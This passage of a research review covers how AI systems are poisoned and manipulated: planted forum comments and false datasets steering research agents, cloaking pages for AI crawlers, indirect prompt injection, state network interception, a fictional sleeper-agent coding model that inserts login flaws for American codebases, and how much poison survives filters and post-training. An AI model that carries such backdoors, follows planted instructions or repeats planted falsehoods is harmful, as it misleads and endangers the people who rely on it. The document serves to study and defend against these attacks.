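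The full-thread test is a better guide to what a comment can do. The planted text made up at most 4% of what the agent retrieved, and the end of a thread is the worst position for it, but 18–31% of all reports still mentioned the invented product. Neither test covered the period before retrieval, when moderators might delete the comment or the search engine might be slow to index it.

Success also depended heavily on the topic. Agents that retrieved a page naming a fake alternative to the AAA, the American motoring club, mentioned it in 45–100% of their reports. For a fake cryptocurrency, the rate was 0–30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models were more sceptical of an unknown coin than of an unknown towing service. For weight-loss supplements, there were almost no suitable pages to target, because the agents seldom retrieved the same user-written page twice.

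In a later experiment, they asked Co-STORM 460 questions adapted from Reddit forums about supplements, many about substances that US regulators have not approved. The agent retrieved the altered text for 21.5% of the questions and recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports. These questions were more varied than the original 176, so 10% is probably the more realistic figure for an attacker who alters one page and hopes to affect answers across a broad subject.

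Commercial products also differ in how often they cite user-written pages. On the same 176 questions, these pages made up 12.1% of the citations in reports from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in reports from OpenAI Deep Research. The researchers could see only what these two products cited, so neither figure measures how often an attack would succeed.

The defences Zhang and colleagues tried did not help much, except for blocking every site with user-written content, which stopped the attack. Filters that remove oddly worded text had worked against earlier attacks that used garbled strings. Here the planted sentences were slightly more fluent than ordinary Reddit comments, so such a filter would have removed genuine comments first. Zhang and colleagues say that blocking the sites makes the reports worse, but they measured only a small drop in the average quality score on Co-STORM,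 from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that the score misses the value of first-hand experience, which is plausible for restaurants but less so for medicine.

### Planted datasets in AI-run research

A scientific dataset is easier to check than a restaurant recommendation, because other data on the same question may contradict it and an agent that analyses it may notice that something is wrong. *Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) tested whether planted data could still change an agent's conclusions.

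They took existing datasets on hiring discrimination, immigration and fertility in Europe, police traffic stops in Philadelphia, the safety of self-driving cars, and the effect of generative AI on motivation. They then made two false versions of each, pushing the conclusion in opposite directions. The real hiring data, for example, ended in 2021 and showed no clear recent change in the gap in callbacks between majority and minority applicants. The researchers added rows from made-up later studies in which the gap grew in one version and shrank in the other. They also wrote a description of each dataset that argued for the false conclusion.

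Three AI research systems then received a request to study each subject: Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (running Gemini 3.1 Pro). One researcher prepared the false data and another wrote the requests, which never mentioned a dataset. Each request came in minimal, targeted and critical wordings, and the critical one asked for close attention to bias and method. Five repeats of every combination made 450 runs.

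The systems downloaded the false dataset in 84% of runs. In 49.56% of runs, the final write-up contained false findings without a caveat, and in another 9.78% it contained them with a caveat or some doubt about the data. Gemini's write-ups contained false findings without a caveat in 62% of its runs, Claude's in 55% and Codex's in 31%. The direction of the falsehood made no measurable difference.

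The systems flagged a problem with the data in only 27 of the 450 runs (6%), and in 23 of those they attributed it to honest error. Some write-ups also helped the attacker. In one, the system claimed that the false dataset was pre-registered, meaning that its makers had published their plan in advance, although nothing in the description said so. In others, the systems criticised the methods behind the genuine data, as the planted description had encouraged.

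The critical wording reduced the damage, and the two probabilities help to explain how. Each wording accounted for 150 runs:

| Wording of the request | Runs that downloaded the false data | Runs with a false conclusion | False conclusions per download |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal | 136 (90.67%) | 92 (61.33%) | 68% |
| Critical | 115 (76.67%) | 40 (26.67%) | 35% |

Most of the improvement seems to have come after the download, when systems set the false data aside, often because it did not suit the more demanding analysis the request called for. Gyevnár and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to systems that never downloaded the data, but if only the download rate had changed, about 78 of the 150 critical runs would have reached a false conclusion, and only 40 did. Systems were hardly better at recognising the tampering, which they flagged in 3% of minimal runs and 6% of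 critical ones.

The download rates are weak evidence of how often an agent would find a planted dataset on the open web. To avoid spreading false data, the researchers kept it in private repositories on four real data-sharing platforms and used a custom search tool that made those repositories look public. They told the systems to try that tool before searching more widely, which made the false dataset easier to find than it would otherwise have been. The rate of false conclusions per download is more informative because it does not depend on this search setup, and it came from far more capable models than the one in the WARP study. All five subjects are socially contested, though, and a system might be harder to mislead about settled physics.

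The researchers then tried two remedies, using the minimal wording. When they added a description of a careful, sceptical scientist to the system's instructions, it still reported false findings without qualification in 17% of runs. When the system instead audited each dataset's origins, it reported none in 150 runs, and the detection rate rose to 77%. For the audit, the system looked for papers that cite the data, checked download counts and similar signs of use, ran simple statistics, compared related datasets and considered whether someone had tampered with the data. Disagreement with related datasets was the best predictor of a high-risk verdict. In three cases, the system also advised against using a genuine dataset. The audit has not been tested against an attacker who knows its five checks.

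### Evidence from live sites

Published tests on the live web are smaller than laboratory studies, but they include the steps that those studies leave out. According to The Tyee's *How Companies Hijack AI Chatbots* (2026), the BBC journalist Thomas Germain wrote a blog post in February 2026 about winning a hot-dog-eating contest that never took place. ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews then described him as the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Nobody else had written about the subject, so no other page competed with his for retrieval or contradicted it.

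In *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, published by the marketing firm Ahrefs, the author invented a brand, gave it an official question-and-answer page, and planted three conflicting accounts of it on a blog, Reddit and Medium. Perplexity and Grok repeated invented founders and locations that the official page contradicted. Because the brand was new, its official page lacked the reputation that a real company's site would have.

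Marketers and criminals already use the method. Companies and marketing agencies have flooded Reddit's r/biohackers forum with promotional and fake posts to influence chatbots, according to *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor. After an early version of the WARP paper became public, moderators of a supplements forum on Reddit also said they were seeing such attacks, and they changed their rules.

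The security company Vigilance Security makes the largest claim, about a campaign it calls Dark Sourcery. It says scammers post false support numbers, email addresses and login pages in forums, reviews and PDF files, and on the websites of universities and public bodies, so that chatbots will repeat them. It counts at least 374 targeted companies, including Delta Air Lines, Lufthansa and JP Morgan Chase. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability*, published in September 2026, describes callers reaching a professional-sounding call centre that charges far more than the official fees. Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima* reports that the researchers called some of the numbers and reached people posing as support staff.

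The figure of 374 comes from the company itself, and the Italian technology site IlSoftware.it cautions that it is not an independent census. It counts the brands that scammers impersonated, not the ones for which a chatbot gave out a false number. Nobody has published how often chatbots do so or how many people have lost money. In the formula's terms, the figure describes attempts and leaves both probabilities unknown. Globes reports that OpenAI closed the researchers' report as "not reproducible" because a model's answers vary between queries. This variation doesn't refute the claim, since an attack that works one time in ten will usually fail when someone repeats the question. But it does mean that a few screenshots can't show how often the attack works.

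Other firms describe the same kind of fraud. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* found scam numbers in searches for Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App support, some aimed at people trying to report an earlier fraud. Gizmodo covered a report by Aurascape, an AI security company, on false support numbers in answers from Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. These firms have a reason to stress such threats because they sell protection against them. Even so, their reports together make it hard to doubt that the fraud exists, though its scale is much less certain.

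Scammers have also used AI answers to send people to fake shops and infected downloads. In TechSpot's *PSA*, a scam-checking service called Ask Silver describes cloned sites of two British retailers, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm, in ChatGPT's shopping results. Russell & Bromley had recently lost its own website after another company absorbed it, so the clones had no official site to compete with. An Ask Silver spokeswoman suggested that someone might have poisoned the underlying model. However, a ChatGPT spokesperson said the company had removed the sites from its search index, which can address a retrieval problem but wouldn't change what a model had learned. TechRadar's *Threat actors are adapting social engineering and monetization strategies* reports that Microsoft has seen AI tools recommend fake download sites for the hardware utilities HWMonitor and CrystalDiskInfo, where victims installed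 malware that gave attackers remote access.

### Showing AI systems a different page

In all these cases, a user who opened the source could read what the system had read. Cloaking removes that check by sending a false page to AI systems and a harmless one to everybody else. The server can distinguish them because each request comes with a network address and usually a label that names the program making it, such as ChatGPT-User. Someone who follows the citation then finds nothing wrong and may conclude that the chatbot made a mistake.

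Cloaking requires control of the server, so an attacker must own a site, take one over or buy a lapsed domain. Commenting on Reddit or editing Wikipedia isn't enough, because those sites' operators control what each visitor gets. The attacker must still get the page into the search results, but can show the search engine's crawler whichever version ranks better.

Criminals already run traffic distribution systems, which send different kinds of visitors to different pages. Recorded Future's *How Threat Actors Are Rizzing Up Your AI for Profit* predicts that the operators will add a category for chatbots, but this is a security company's forecast, not a report of attacks it has observed. It also estimates that an attacker who controls two or three of the 10 to 20 sources a chatbot reads for a complex question has 15–30% influence over the answer. That estimate is doubtful because it treats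 every source as equally important. In the WARP study, the planted words made up between 0.1% and 3.1% of what the agents retrieved, yet the invented product appeared in 38–51% of the affected reports.

A developer can look for cloaking by fetching the same page twice, once openly and once from an address that looks like an ordinary visitor's. A mismatch doesn't prove an attack, because many legitimate sites change their pages by country, device or time of day.

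### False information and hidden instructions

The planted texts described so far make false claims, which the system repeats because it treats them as evidence. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker instead places instructions on a page or in a file, often where a human visitor won't see them, and the system follows them as if they came from the user. For the attack to work, the text must still be retrieved, but the model then has to follow its instructions rather than accept its claims as true.

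Developers can train models to resist planted instructions, and filter them out, more easily than false claims, because there is seldom a legitimate reason for a web page to contain instructions to a chatbot. Zou and colleagues noted in 2024 that detectors in earlier studies caught injected instructions reliably and with few false alarms, and gave this as a reason for an attacker to prefer false claims. Developers can't train a model to ignore every factual claim on the web, because the model searches the web to find such claims.

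Hidden instructions are more dangerous when a system can act. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that the problem comes from connecting models to outside data and tools, and that defences designed for systems that only produce text do not work well for systems that run commands or make payments. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction might do something unrelated to the user's request, such as sending a private file to a stranger, which goes beyond the distorted answer that a false claim can cause.

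The evidence from real websites mostly concerns advertising. A search-marketing expert told The Tyee in April 2026 that some companies hide prompts instructing language models to remember them as a trusted source or to recommend their brands. He described this as one of the more innocuous methods and gave no figures for how many sites use it or how often it works.

The distinction is less clear when the user has asked for instructions. If an attacker adds a false step to the volunteer's installation guide, the step looks like the others, and an agent that follows it is doing what the user wanted. A filter for commands addressed to AI systems would miss the false step, and removing every command would leave the user without a guide.

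## The view that the gravest attacks need a state's reach

A third group accepts that planting content takes few resources, but thinks the attacks with the worst consequences need resources that only a state has. Unlike someone who only plants pages, a state has some power over which sites a developer trusts, which users read the altered text and which pages get past the filters. It can alter a reputable site's pages on their way to a reader, show the false version only to one embassy or one crawler, and steal a developer's filtering rules before it writes anything. Such operations belong near the top of RAND's scale.

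Banerjee and Aarne support this view by pointing to past state operations against nuclear programmes and industrial control systems. They concede that, at current AI capabilities, a state has little reason to spend heavily on making a rival's model perform worse. They worry more about hidden behaviour, and their main example depends on inside knowledge.

### What stolen filtering rules are worth

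Banerjee and Aarne's example is fictional and set in late 2028, when AI agents write about 95% of new code at the top American technology companies. Chinese intelligence officers steal engineers' credentials by sending phishing messages to an AI company's staff. They learn how the company filters its data and fill public code repositories with material that passes the filters. This material goes into the company's next coding agent.

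The new agent writes sound code for most customers. But when it detects signs of an American codebase, such as naming styles that only federal contractors use, it adds subtle flaws, for example in login checks. It does this rarely enough that the flaws look like an AI system's ordinary mistakes. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies use the code, and Chinese intelligence exploits the flaws to get into financial and military systems. The company discovers the backdoor nine months later, when nobody can tell the sound code from the poisoned code.

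Criminals also send phishing messages, and anyone can post to a public repository. A state's resources matter more for controlling the backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that the officers could use a secret phrase as the trigger and have agents inside the target organisations add it to files there. Few criminal gangs have people inside dozens of companies and government agencies. The officers could also require two triggers at once, such as an American codebase and the name of a particular company, so that the developer's own tests would be unlikely to set off the backdoor.

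Intruders inside the company would still use the open web to plant their data, likely in part because stolen credentials may let them read the filters but not change the training data. Changes made inside could also show up in the company's logs, whereas a planted repository looks like any other.

A calculation in the same report helps to show what the stolen rules are worth. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens. From the experiment by Souly and colleagues, they take it that 250 poisoned documents, or about 287,000 tokens, must reach the model. (They assume shorter documents than Souly and colleagues used, which changes the number of tokens but not the number of documents.) If a filter removes a share r of the poisoned text, the attacker has to publish N tokens, where

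N = 287,000 / (1 − r)

If a filter removes 99.9% of the poison, the attacker must publish 287 million tokens, or about 250,000 documents. If it removes 99%, the attacker must publish 29 million tokens, or about 25,000 documents. Banerjee and Aarne stress that these amounts are small, since 287 million tokens is only 0.00029% of the training data. But publishing 250,000 documents is a large campaign, and an attacker who knows how to get every document past the filter needs only 250.

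The calculation probably understates the value of the stolen rules, because it treats each document as having a separate one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through. Real filters apply the same tests to every document, so a filter that catches one of the attacker's pages will probably catch thousands of similar ones. An outsider who guesses the rules wrong may get nothing through.

The calculation also assumes that the filter never removes good text. If it wrongly removed 1%, the developer would lose a trillion tokens. Developers therefore have a reason to filter less strictly, which makes planting malicious text easier for everyone and the stolen rules less useful. The rules could also go out of date if the developer changes its filters before the next training run.

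### Answering before the real server

While knowing the filters helps an attacker plant new pages, interception lets an attacker alter pages that a developer already trusts. If a state can alter traffic between the volunteer's site and an AI company, it can give the company's crawler false installation steps while everybody else gets the real ones. This resembles cloaking, except that the attacker doesn't need to control the site. The false page also benefits from the site's search ranking, and no moderator sees it.

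One way to do this is to answer a request before the real server does. According to documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, the US National Security Agency (NSA) has a tool called QUANTUMINSERT that does this. Fox-IT's *Deep dive into QUANTUM INSERT* (2015) explains how it works. One computer watches internet traffic for a request from a chosen person, who might be identified by a tracking cookie. It alerts a second computer, which sends a forged reply with the connection details the real reply will have. The browser accepts whichever reply arrives first and ignores the other.

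The NSA used the forged reply to send people to a server that tried to infect their computers. LinkedIn and Slashdot were among the sites it used, according to CIO's *Fox-IT releases answer to NSA's 'Quantum Insert' attack*. A related NSA tool, QUANTUMCOPPER, disrupted or corrupted files as people downloaded or uploaded them. Corrupting files this way is closer to poisoning a dataset, but the leaked table describes the tool in only a few words.

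Fox-IT, a Dutch security company, reproduced the attack on its own machines, first in a laboratory and then over the internet. It concluded that anyone who can watch the traffic and send forged packets could do the same, but that doing it on a large scale takes substantial resources and fast infrastructure. A state has an advantage wherever the traffic crosses its territory.

Encryption prevents the forged reply from working, because the attacker doesn't have the connection's keys. It doesn't help if the first request is unencrypted, as happens when a browser or crawler follows an old "http" link. A site can tell browsers to use only encrypted connections from then on, a measure called HSTS, which Fox-IT says reduces the attack's effectiveness. The attack is also harder against sites that deliver their pages from servers close to the reader, because the forged reply has to arrive before the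 real one.

The attack leaves a trace because the real reply still arrives. A recording of the traffic shows two packets with the same sequence number and different contents. The forged packet has often taken a shorter route, which can show up in a counter that falls by one at each step. But someone has to be recording traffic near the target to see any of this, and a crawler's operator would have to do so while fetching billions of pages.

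### Replacing the reply

An attacker whose equipment sits directly on the route can stop a request and send its own answer, so it doesn't have to reply faster than the real server. Citizen Lab's *China's Great Cannon* (2015) describes a system that did this on the links where international traffic enters the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom. Marczak, Weaver and colleagues call it a selective man-in-the-middle tool run by a nation-state in *An Analysis of China's "Great Cannon"*.

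The targets were GreatFire.org, which helps people in China reach blocked websites, and two pages it ran on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The attackers used the browsers of ordinary people outside China who visited sites with advertising or analytics from Baidu, the Chinese search company. When a browser requested certain Baidu scripts, the system sometimes dropped the request and returned a malicious script that made the browser help flood the targets with traffic.

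In one test, Citizen Lab's researchers sent 30,000 requests from three addresses and received 526 malicious replies, or 1.75%. A fourth address received none. Unlike in QUANTUMINSERT attacks, no genuine reply followed the malicious ones. When the researchers resent the same request, Baidu's server responded as if the request were new, which showed that the first one had not arrived.

Duplicate replies are therefore not a reliable sign of interception, but the researchers found other evidence. The forged packets had the same unusual numbering pattern as those from the Great Firewall, China's censorship system, and the system that sent them operated on the same links. Citizen Lab attributed the attack to the Chinese government partly for these reasons.

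The Great Cannon selected traffic by its destination, Baidu's servers. Citizen Lab said a simple change would let it select by the sender's address instead and deliver malicious content to one chosen target, though nobody had seen it used this way. A similar system could single out AI crawlers by their addresses, as cloaking does. If it tampered with 1.75% of requests, someone who fetched a suspicious page again would almost always get the genuine version. They would notice the difference only if they had kept the first copy, and even then it might be the result of an edit by the site's owner.

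Encryption prevents this kind of replacement as well, and Citizen Lab called for the web to adopt it urgently. An operator on the route can still keep pages from a crawler by blocking the encrypted connection, but it can't easily block a single page, because encryption hides which page the visitor requested. China once blocked all of GitHub and lifted the block within two days, after local programmers objected. Blocking a site only for foreign crawlers would probably cause less outcry.

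### Falsifying DNS answers

An attacker can also falsify DNS answers to send the reader to the wrong server. In August 2024, the security company Volexity reported that a group it calls StormBamboo had broken into an internet provider and done this to the provider's customers. Other companies call the group Evasive Panda and link it to China.

StormBamboo changed the DNS answers for domains that certain programs contacted to look for updates. These programs used an unencrypted connection to request a small text file listing the latest version number and where to download it. They did not properly check that the installer came from the software's maker. The false DNS answers sent them to the attackers' server, which supplied its own text file and an infected installer. The programs then installed the malware without the user doing anything.

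Volexity first suspected the victim's own firewall, then traced the tampering to the provider. The false answers stopped as soon as the provider restarted some equipment and took other parts offline, but nobody identified the compromised device. SecurityWeek notes that Volexity did not name the victims. An expert quoted in TechRepublic's *StormBamboo Compromises ISP to Spread Malware via Updates* said it is hard to tell from outside whether the group has broken into other providers.

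Later findings by the security company Kaspersky, summarised by Thailand's computer emergency response team (ThaiCERT, 2025), suggest that the group operated more widely, with victims in Turkey, China and India. The attackers falsified answers for Tencent's update servers and for dictionary.com, an ordinary reference site that an AI system might read.

Volexity found an even closer parallel in an earlier case, in which attackers altered web pages as people browsed. They added a pop-up with a prompt to update the browser, and the supposed update was malware. The program they used, which Volexity calls CATCHDNS, could also answer chosen requests with a prepared page. Its operator could limit the false page to one reader's address and have the program stop after a set number of replies, so that anyone who checked later would get the real page.

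If a crawler uses encryption and checks certificates, a false DNS answer usually only makes the connection fail, but unencrypted pages remain exposed. IMDA's *StormBamboo uses Internet Service Providers to deploy DNS poisoning campaign*, an advisory from a Singaporean regulator, recommends DNSSEC, which adds digital signatures to DNS records so that forged answers can be detected. This works only if the site's owner has signed the records and the system looking them up checks the signatures. Without DNSSEC, an investigator can compare the crawler's DNS answers with those that other networks received, if somebody kept records of them.

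### Diverting routes to obtain a certificate

Sun, Apostolaki and colleagues (2020) observe in *Securing Internet Applications from Routing Attacks* that people usually think of false route announcements as a way to eavesdrop or cut off a service. The paper surveys attacks that use routing to undermine particular applications, including the Tor anonymity network, bitcoin and certificate authorities.

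Certificate authorities matter most for web data, because a false certificate lets an attacker impersonate an encrypted site. *Bamboozling certificate authorities with BGP* (Birge-Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2018) analysed how an attacker could get one by diverting traffic meant for the victim's domain. The attacker requests a certificate for the victim's site, and the authority asks for a particular file on the site as proof of control. The attacker then announces a false route, which sends the authority's request for the file to the attacker's server. That server returns the right file, so the authority concludes that the attacker controls the site and signs the certificate.

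The attacker can then withdraw the false route and keep the certificate. To alter what a crawler receives, they must also intercept the crawler's connection, either by announcing another false route or by using a network that the connection already crosses. The crawler accepts the false page over a properly encrypted connection because the authority mistakenly issued the attacker a valid certificate.

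Authorities have also made mistakes that attackers could exploit without diverting traffic. Birge-Lee and colleagues report that the authority WoSign issued certificates to people who could show control of any port at a domain. A port is a channel that a program on a server uses, and authorities are supposed to accept only the ports for established services such as web and email. On a shared server, an ordinary user may be able to run a program on another port.

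The main defence against diverted routes is to repeat the test from several places on the internet, since a false route may affect only some of them. Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues (2023), in *How Effective is Multiple-Vantage-Point Domain Control Validation?*, found that more authorities were adopting this defence but few researchers had measured how well it worked. Their method accounts for attacks on the DNS servers involved in the test, because an attacker who can misdirect the lookup may not need to divert traffic to the website.

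This kind of attack leaves more evidence than a forged reply to an unencrypted request. Other networks can record the false route, and the certificate may appear in public logs. A state that already carries the traffic between the certificate authority and the site could attack without announcing a false route, but it would still need the certificate.

### What encrypted traffic still reveals

An observer who can't get a false certificate can still see how much encrypted data passes and when. In November 2025, Microsoft described an attack called Whisper Leak that uses this information to guess what somebody is discussing with a chatbot. Chatbots usually send an answer in pieces as the model produces it, so an observer at an internet provider sees a series of encrypted packets whose sizes and timing vary with the words in the answer.

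Microsoft researchers used a language model to generate 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering. They kept 20 of these for testing and mixed the rest with questions from a set of 11,716 on other subjects. They trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations using packet sizes, timing or both. For many chatbots, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of its alerts that were correct and the share of relevant conversations it found.

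The researchers also estimated how well the attack would work if only one conversation in 10,000 was about the topic. For many of the chatbots, an observer could find 5–50% of the relevant conversations with no false alarms. Microsoft cautions that these are projections from limited test data. OpenAI, Mistral, Microsoft and xAI have since added protections. OpenAI's adds random text of varying length to each piece of the answer. Microsoft copied this for its Azure service and found that it weakened the attack enough that the company no longer considers it a practical risk there.

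The observer in this attack can delay or block the answer but can't change it. TLS attaches a check value to each piece of data, and producing a valid one requires the connection's secret key.

A state might still use what it observes to prepare another attack. The time and destination of a crawler's connections could show when it visits a site, and the amount of data transferred might suggest which public page it downloaded. Whisper Leak didn't test this because it studied conversations between people and chatbots.

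### Defeating encryption on the victim's device

Russian state hackers targeted foreign embassies in Moscow, getting around encryption by making their victims' computers trust the wrong certificates. Microsoft's *Frozen in transit* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group it calls Secret Blizzard, which the US government identifies as part of Russia's Federal Security Service. The group operated from inside Russian internet providers, probably with the help of the country's official wiretapping system.

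Windows computers check whether they are online by contacting a Microsoft address over unencrypted HTTP, and the attackers redirected that check to their own site. The site probably displayed a certificate error and prompted the user to download a program, which posed as an installer for Kaspersky's antivirus software. If the user approved it, the program installed two root certificates. Root certificates determine which authorities a computer trusts, so the attackers could now vouch for false versions of other sites.

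Microsoft thinks this let the group read most of the victims' browsing, including some login credentials. It describes spying and doesn't report that the group altered any web page shown to a reader, although the same position would have allowed it. The program left clear traces on each computer, including the root certificates and a new administrator account. Microsoft advises organisations in Moscow to send all their traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a trusted network, or to use a connection that the host country doesn't control, such as a satellite link.

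The method would be hard to use against a crawler, because a crawler has no user to download and approve a fake antivirus installer. The attacker would have to break into the crawler's computers to change the certificates they trust, and someone with that much access could alter the pages directly.

### Precedents and evidence about AI systems

None of these operations altered data on its way to an AI system. They show that states, and groups linked to them, can select and alter internet traffic:

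| Operation | Attacker's position | Target | Known period | Account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QUANTUMINSERT | Beside the traffic, ideally near the target | Selected individuals | Capability since 2005 | Fox-IT |
| Great Cannon | On links into two Chinese networks | GreatFire.org and its GitHub pages | March 2015; still active in early April | Citizen Lab |
| StormBamboo | Inside an internet provider | Unnamed organisations | Discovered in mid-2023 | Volexity |
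| Evasive Panda (the same group) | Able to alter DNS answers | Victims in Turkey, China and India | November 2022 to 2024 | ThaiCERT |
| Secret Blizzard | Inside Russian internet providers | Embassies in Moscow | Since at least 2024 | Microsoft |

The attackers wanted to infect computers, spy on people or disrupt a service, and could soon tell whether they had succeeded. Someone who alters a page for a crawler would have to get it through the filters and hope that it affected the model. Attacking retrieval is more like what they did, because a false page can change the next answer, but the attacker would have to intercept the right request at the right moment.

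All of the detailed accounts also involve an unencrypted connection at some stage. They are good evidence of what happens to unprotected traffic, but weaker evidence that a state could alter encrypted pages for a crawler that checks certificates. Research on false certificates shows how a state might do that, though it concerns websites in general.

Geography also limits a state. It can most easily intercept traffic to and from sites in its own country, where it may also be able to order a site's owner to change a page. Interception is more useful when the owner would refuse or publicise the order, or when the state wants only the crawler to see the altered page. To intercept traffic between two foreign countries, a state needs a false route, a compromised provider abroad or access to a cable.

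Still, the lack of a known case doesn't show that no state has tried. Volexity discovered StormBamboo's tampering because it was investigating infected computers. A false paragraph in a training set doesn't infect computers, and the developer may never compare it with the original page. But Banerjee and Aarne, who consider states the most likely attackers, list network intrusion, recruited insiders, compromised suppliers and social engineering as ways for states to get in, and don't include interception.

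### Breaking into the organisations that hold the data

An attacker who breaks into a supplier may not have to defeat encryption in transit, because the supplier must be able to read the data to process it. An intruder at a dataset's host could replace a file that many developers download. An intruder at a crawl operator could alter pages after the crawler had fetched them correctly, and the original sites would show no sign of tampering. An intruder at a search company could change the index or the ranking, which would affect answers much sooner than a new training run would.

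Data contractors write and rate examples for post-training, and outsiders can seldom reach these examples. Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably check them less strictly than web data, because developers expect tampering on the web and may underestimate the threat from insiders. They recommend extra scrutiny of data from outside suppliers such as Scale AI, and say researchers still need to develop ways for suppliers to prove that nobody has altered the data.

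An intruder at the AI company could also replace a good filter with a less accurate one, or corrupt its training data, so that more planted pages get through. To detect this, Banerjee and Aarne suggest that developers regularly test the filters on samples they should catch. They also suggest dividing the work among teams so that no single employee knows the whole system, which would limit what an intruder could learn from one stolen account. They acknowledge that this could slow the work, produce worse filters and give more power to the few people who do know the whole system.

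StormBamboo's attack on an internet provider is a precedent for breaking into one organisation to reach another, but it didn't involve AI data. In Banerjee and Aarne's own example of a real attack on an AI model, Pliny used text in public repositories and didn't break into anything. A breach at a dataset host or contractor would not by itself prove poisoning, because an intruder who copied the data may not have been able to change it. But a copy could help an attacker plant data elsewhere, as the stolen filtering rules do in the fictional case.

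## The view that practical obstacles blunt most attacks

Sceptics accept most of the laboratory results but doubt that they carry over to AI products in use. Most experiments begin with the poison already in the training data. Outside the laboratory, a crawler has to copy the planted page, the developer's filters have to keep it, and its effect has to survive later training. The page also has to compete with accurate pages on the same subject, which usually outnumber it. If a page had an even chance at each of these four steps, it would succeed one time in sixteen, and sceptics think the real odds are much worse. They also point out that people have warned about poisoning for years, but hardly any documented attack has changed a major model.

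The multiplication is sound for a single page. But an attacker who can publish thousands of pages doesn't need good odds for each one, so the sceptics' case depends on how low each page's odds are.

### What filters let through

Developers discard much of the web text they collect before training. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an openly published family of language models, describes rules that drop pages with spam phrases or a lot of repetition, followed by three rounds of deduplication. The developers delete exact copies, then near-copies, such as an article that several sites carry under different headers, and finally repeated passages inside the remaining pages. Deduplication works against an attacker who pastes one text all over the web, but much less well against one who uses a language model to write thousands of different versions.

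Some developers go further. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes fine-tuning separate language models to score web pages for quality and to remove advertisements and menus line by line. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a blunter method, which sorted Russian-language data into 200 topics and removed those with keywords related to geopolitics, history, war and LGBT subjects. That should remove much Russian war propaganda, but it also removes accurate Russian writing about the war.

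In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured how much planted text gets past such filters, using comments that an attacker might leave on other people's websites. They replaced real comments with planted ones in their own copies of pages from a Common Crawl archive, then ran the pages through the public filters that the Olmo 3 developers use. The table applies the rates they measured to a million random pages.

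| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left out of 1 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

About 0.13% of the pages an attacker targets end up in the training data with the planted comment. An attacker would have to try to comment on about 187,000 random pages to place 250 comments, the number of documents that worked for Souly and colleagues. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible for someone with automated posting tools.

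The attacker's real workload is smaller because most of those pages have no comments and need only a quick look. Someone who posts only on pages with comments would need about 6,300 comments, or perhaps 2,600 if they also chose only pages in English. The obstacle is therefore much smaller than it appears from the 0.13% figure.

Other parts of the estimate favour the attacker, however. Graf and colleagues treated every page with comments as open to attack, but in their survey of comment platforms only 23% of such pages let people post without an account. They posted nothing on live sites, so they couldn't count the comments that spam filters and moderators would have removed. The comparison with 250 documents is also loose. The planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while Souly and colleagues' documents were many times longer, and nobody has shown that 250 comments that short would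 be enough.

The filters mostly judged the page around the comment. Pages with planted comments passed 5.5% of the time and pages with their original comments 7.2%, a difference Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. They also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback, but survival did not improve significantly. Filtering rules are stolen in Banerjee and Aarne's fictional case, but having the complete rules was of little use to Graf and colleagues for writing comments. The rules might be more useful to an attacker who writes whole pages.

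Some routes of attack fail altogether. Buying advertisements is a poor way to poison a language model, even though it puts text on thousands of reputable sites. Advertising networks usually load an advertisement after the page opens and keep it separate from the page's text, so a crawler that saves that text doesn't collect the advertiser's words. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements.

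Another obstacle is that some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues simulated this by asking GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia. Random characters, like those in the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted, survived in only 1.2% of pages, and trigger strings meant to unlock harmful answers survived in 6.7%. But claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

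### What later training removes

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues ran the first test of whether poison planted in pre-training data outlasts post-training. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on sample conversations and trained them to prefer the better of two answers, using data meant to make them helpful and safe.

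Three of the four planted behaviours survived. One trigger made models produce gibberish, in some cases for every prompt, and this still worked when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. Another made them repeat the private instructions in their context. The third behaviour needed no trigger and made models favour a chosen product or a false fact, such as California being larger than Texas.

The fourth trigger was supposed to make models comply with harmful requests, but after post-training the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones, though the trigger often made them write nonsense. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complicated behaviour. Safety training also works directly against this behaviour, whereas nothing in post-training was aimed at the other three.

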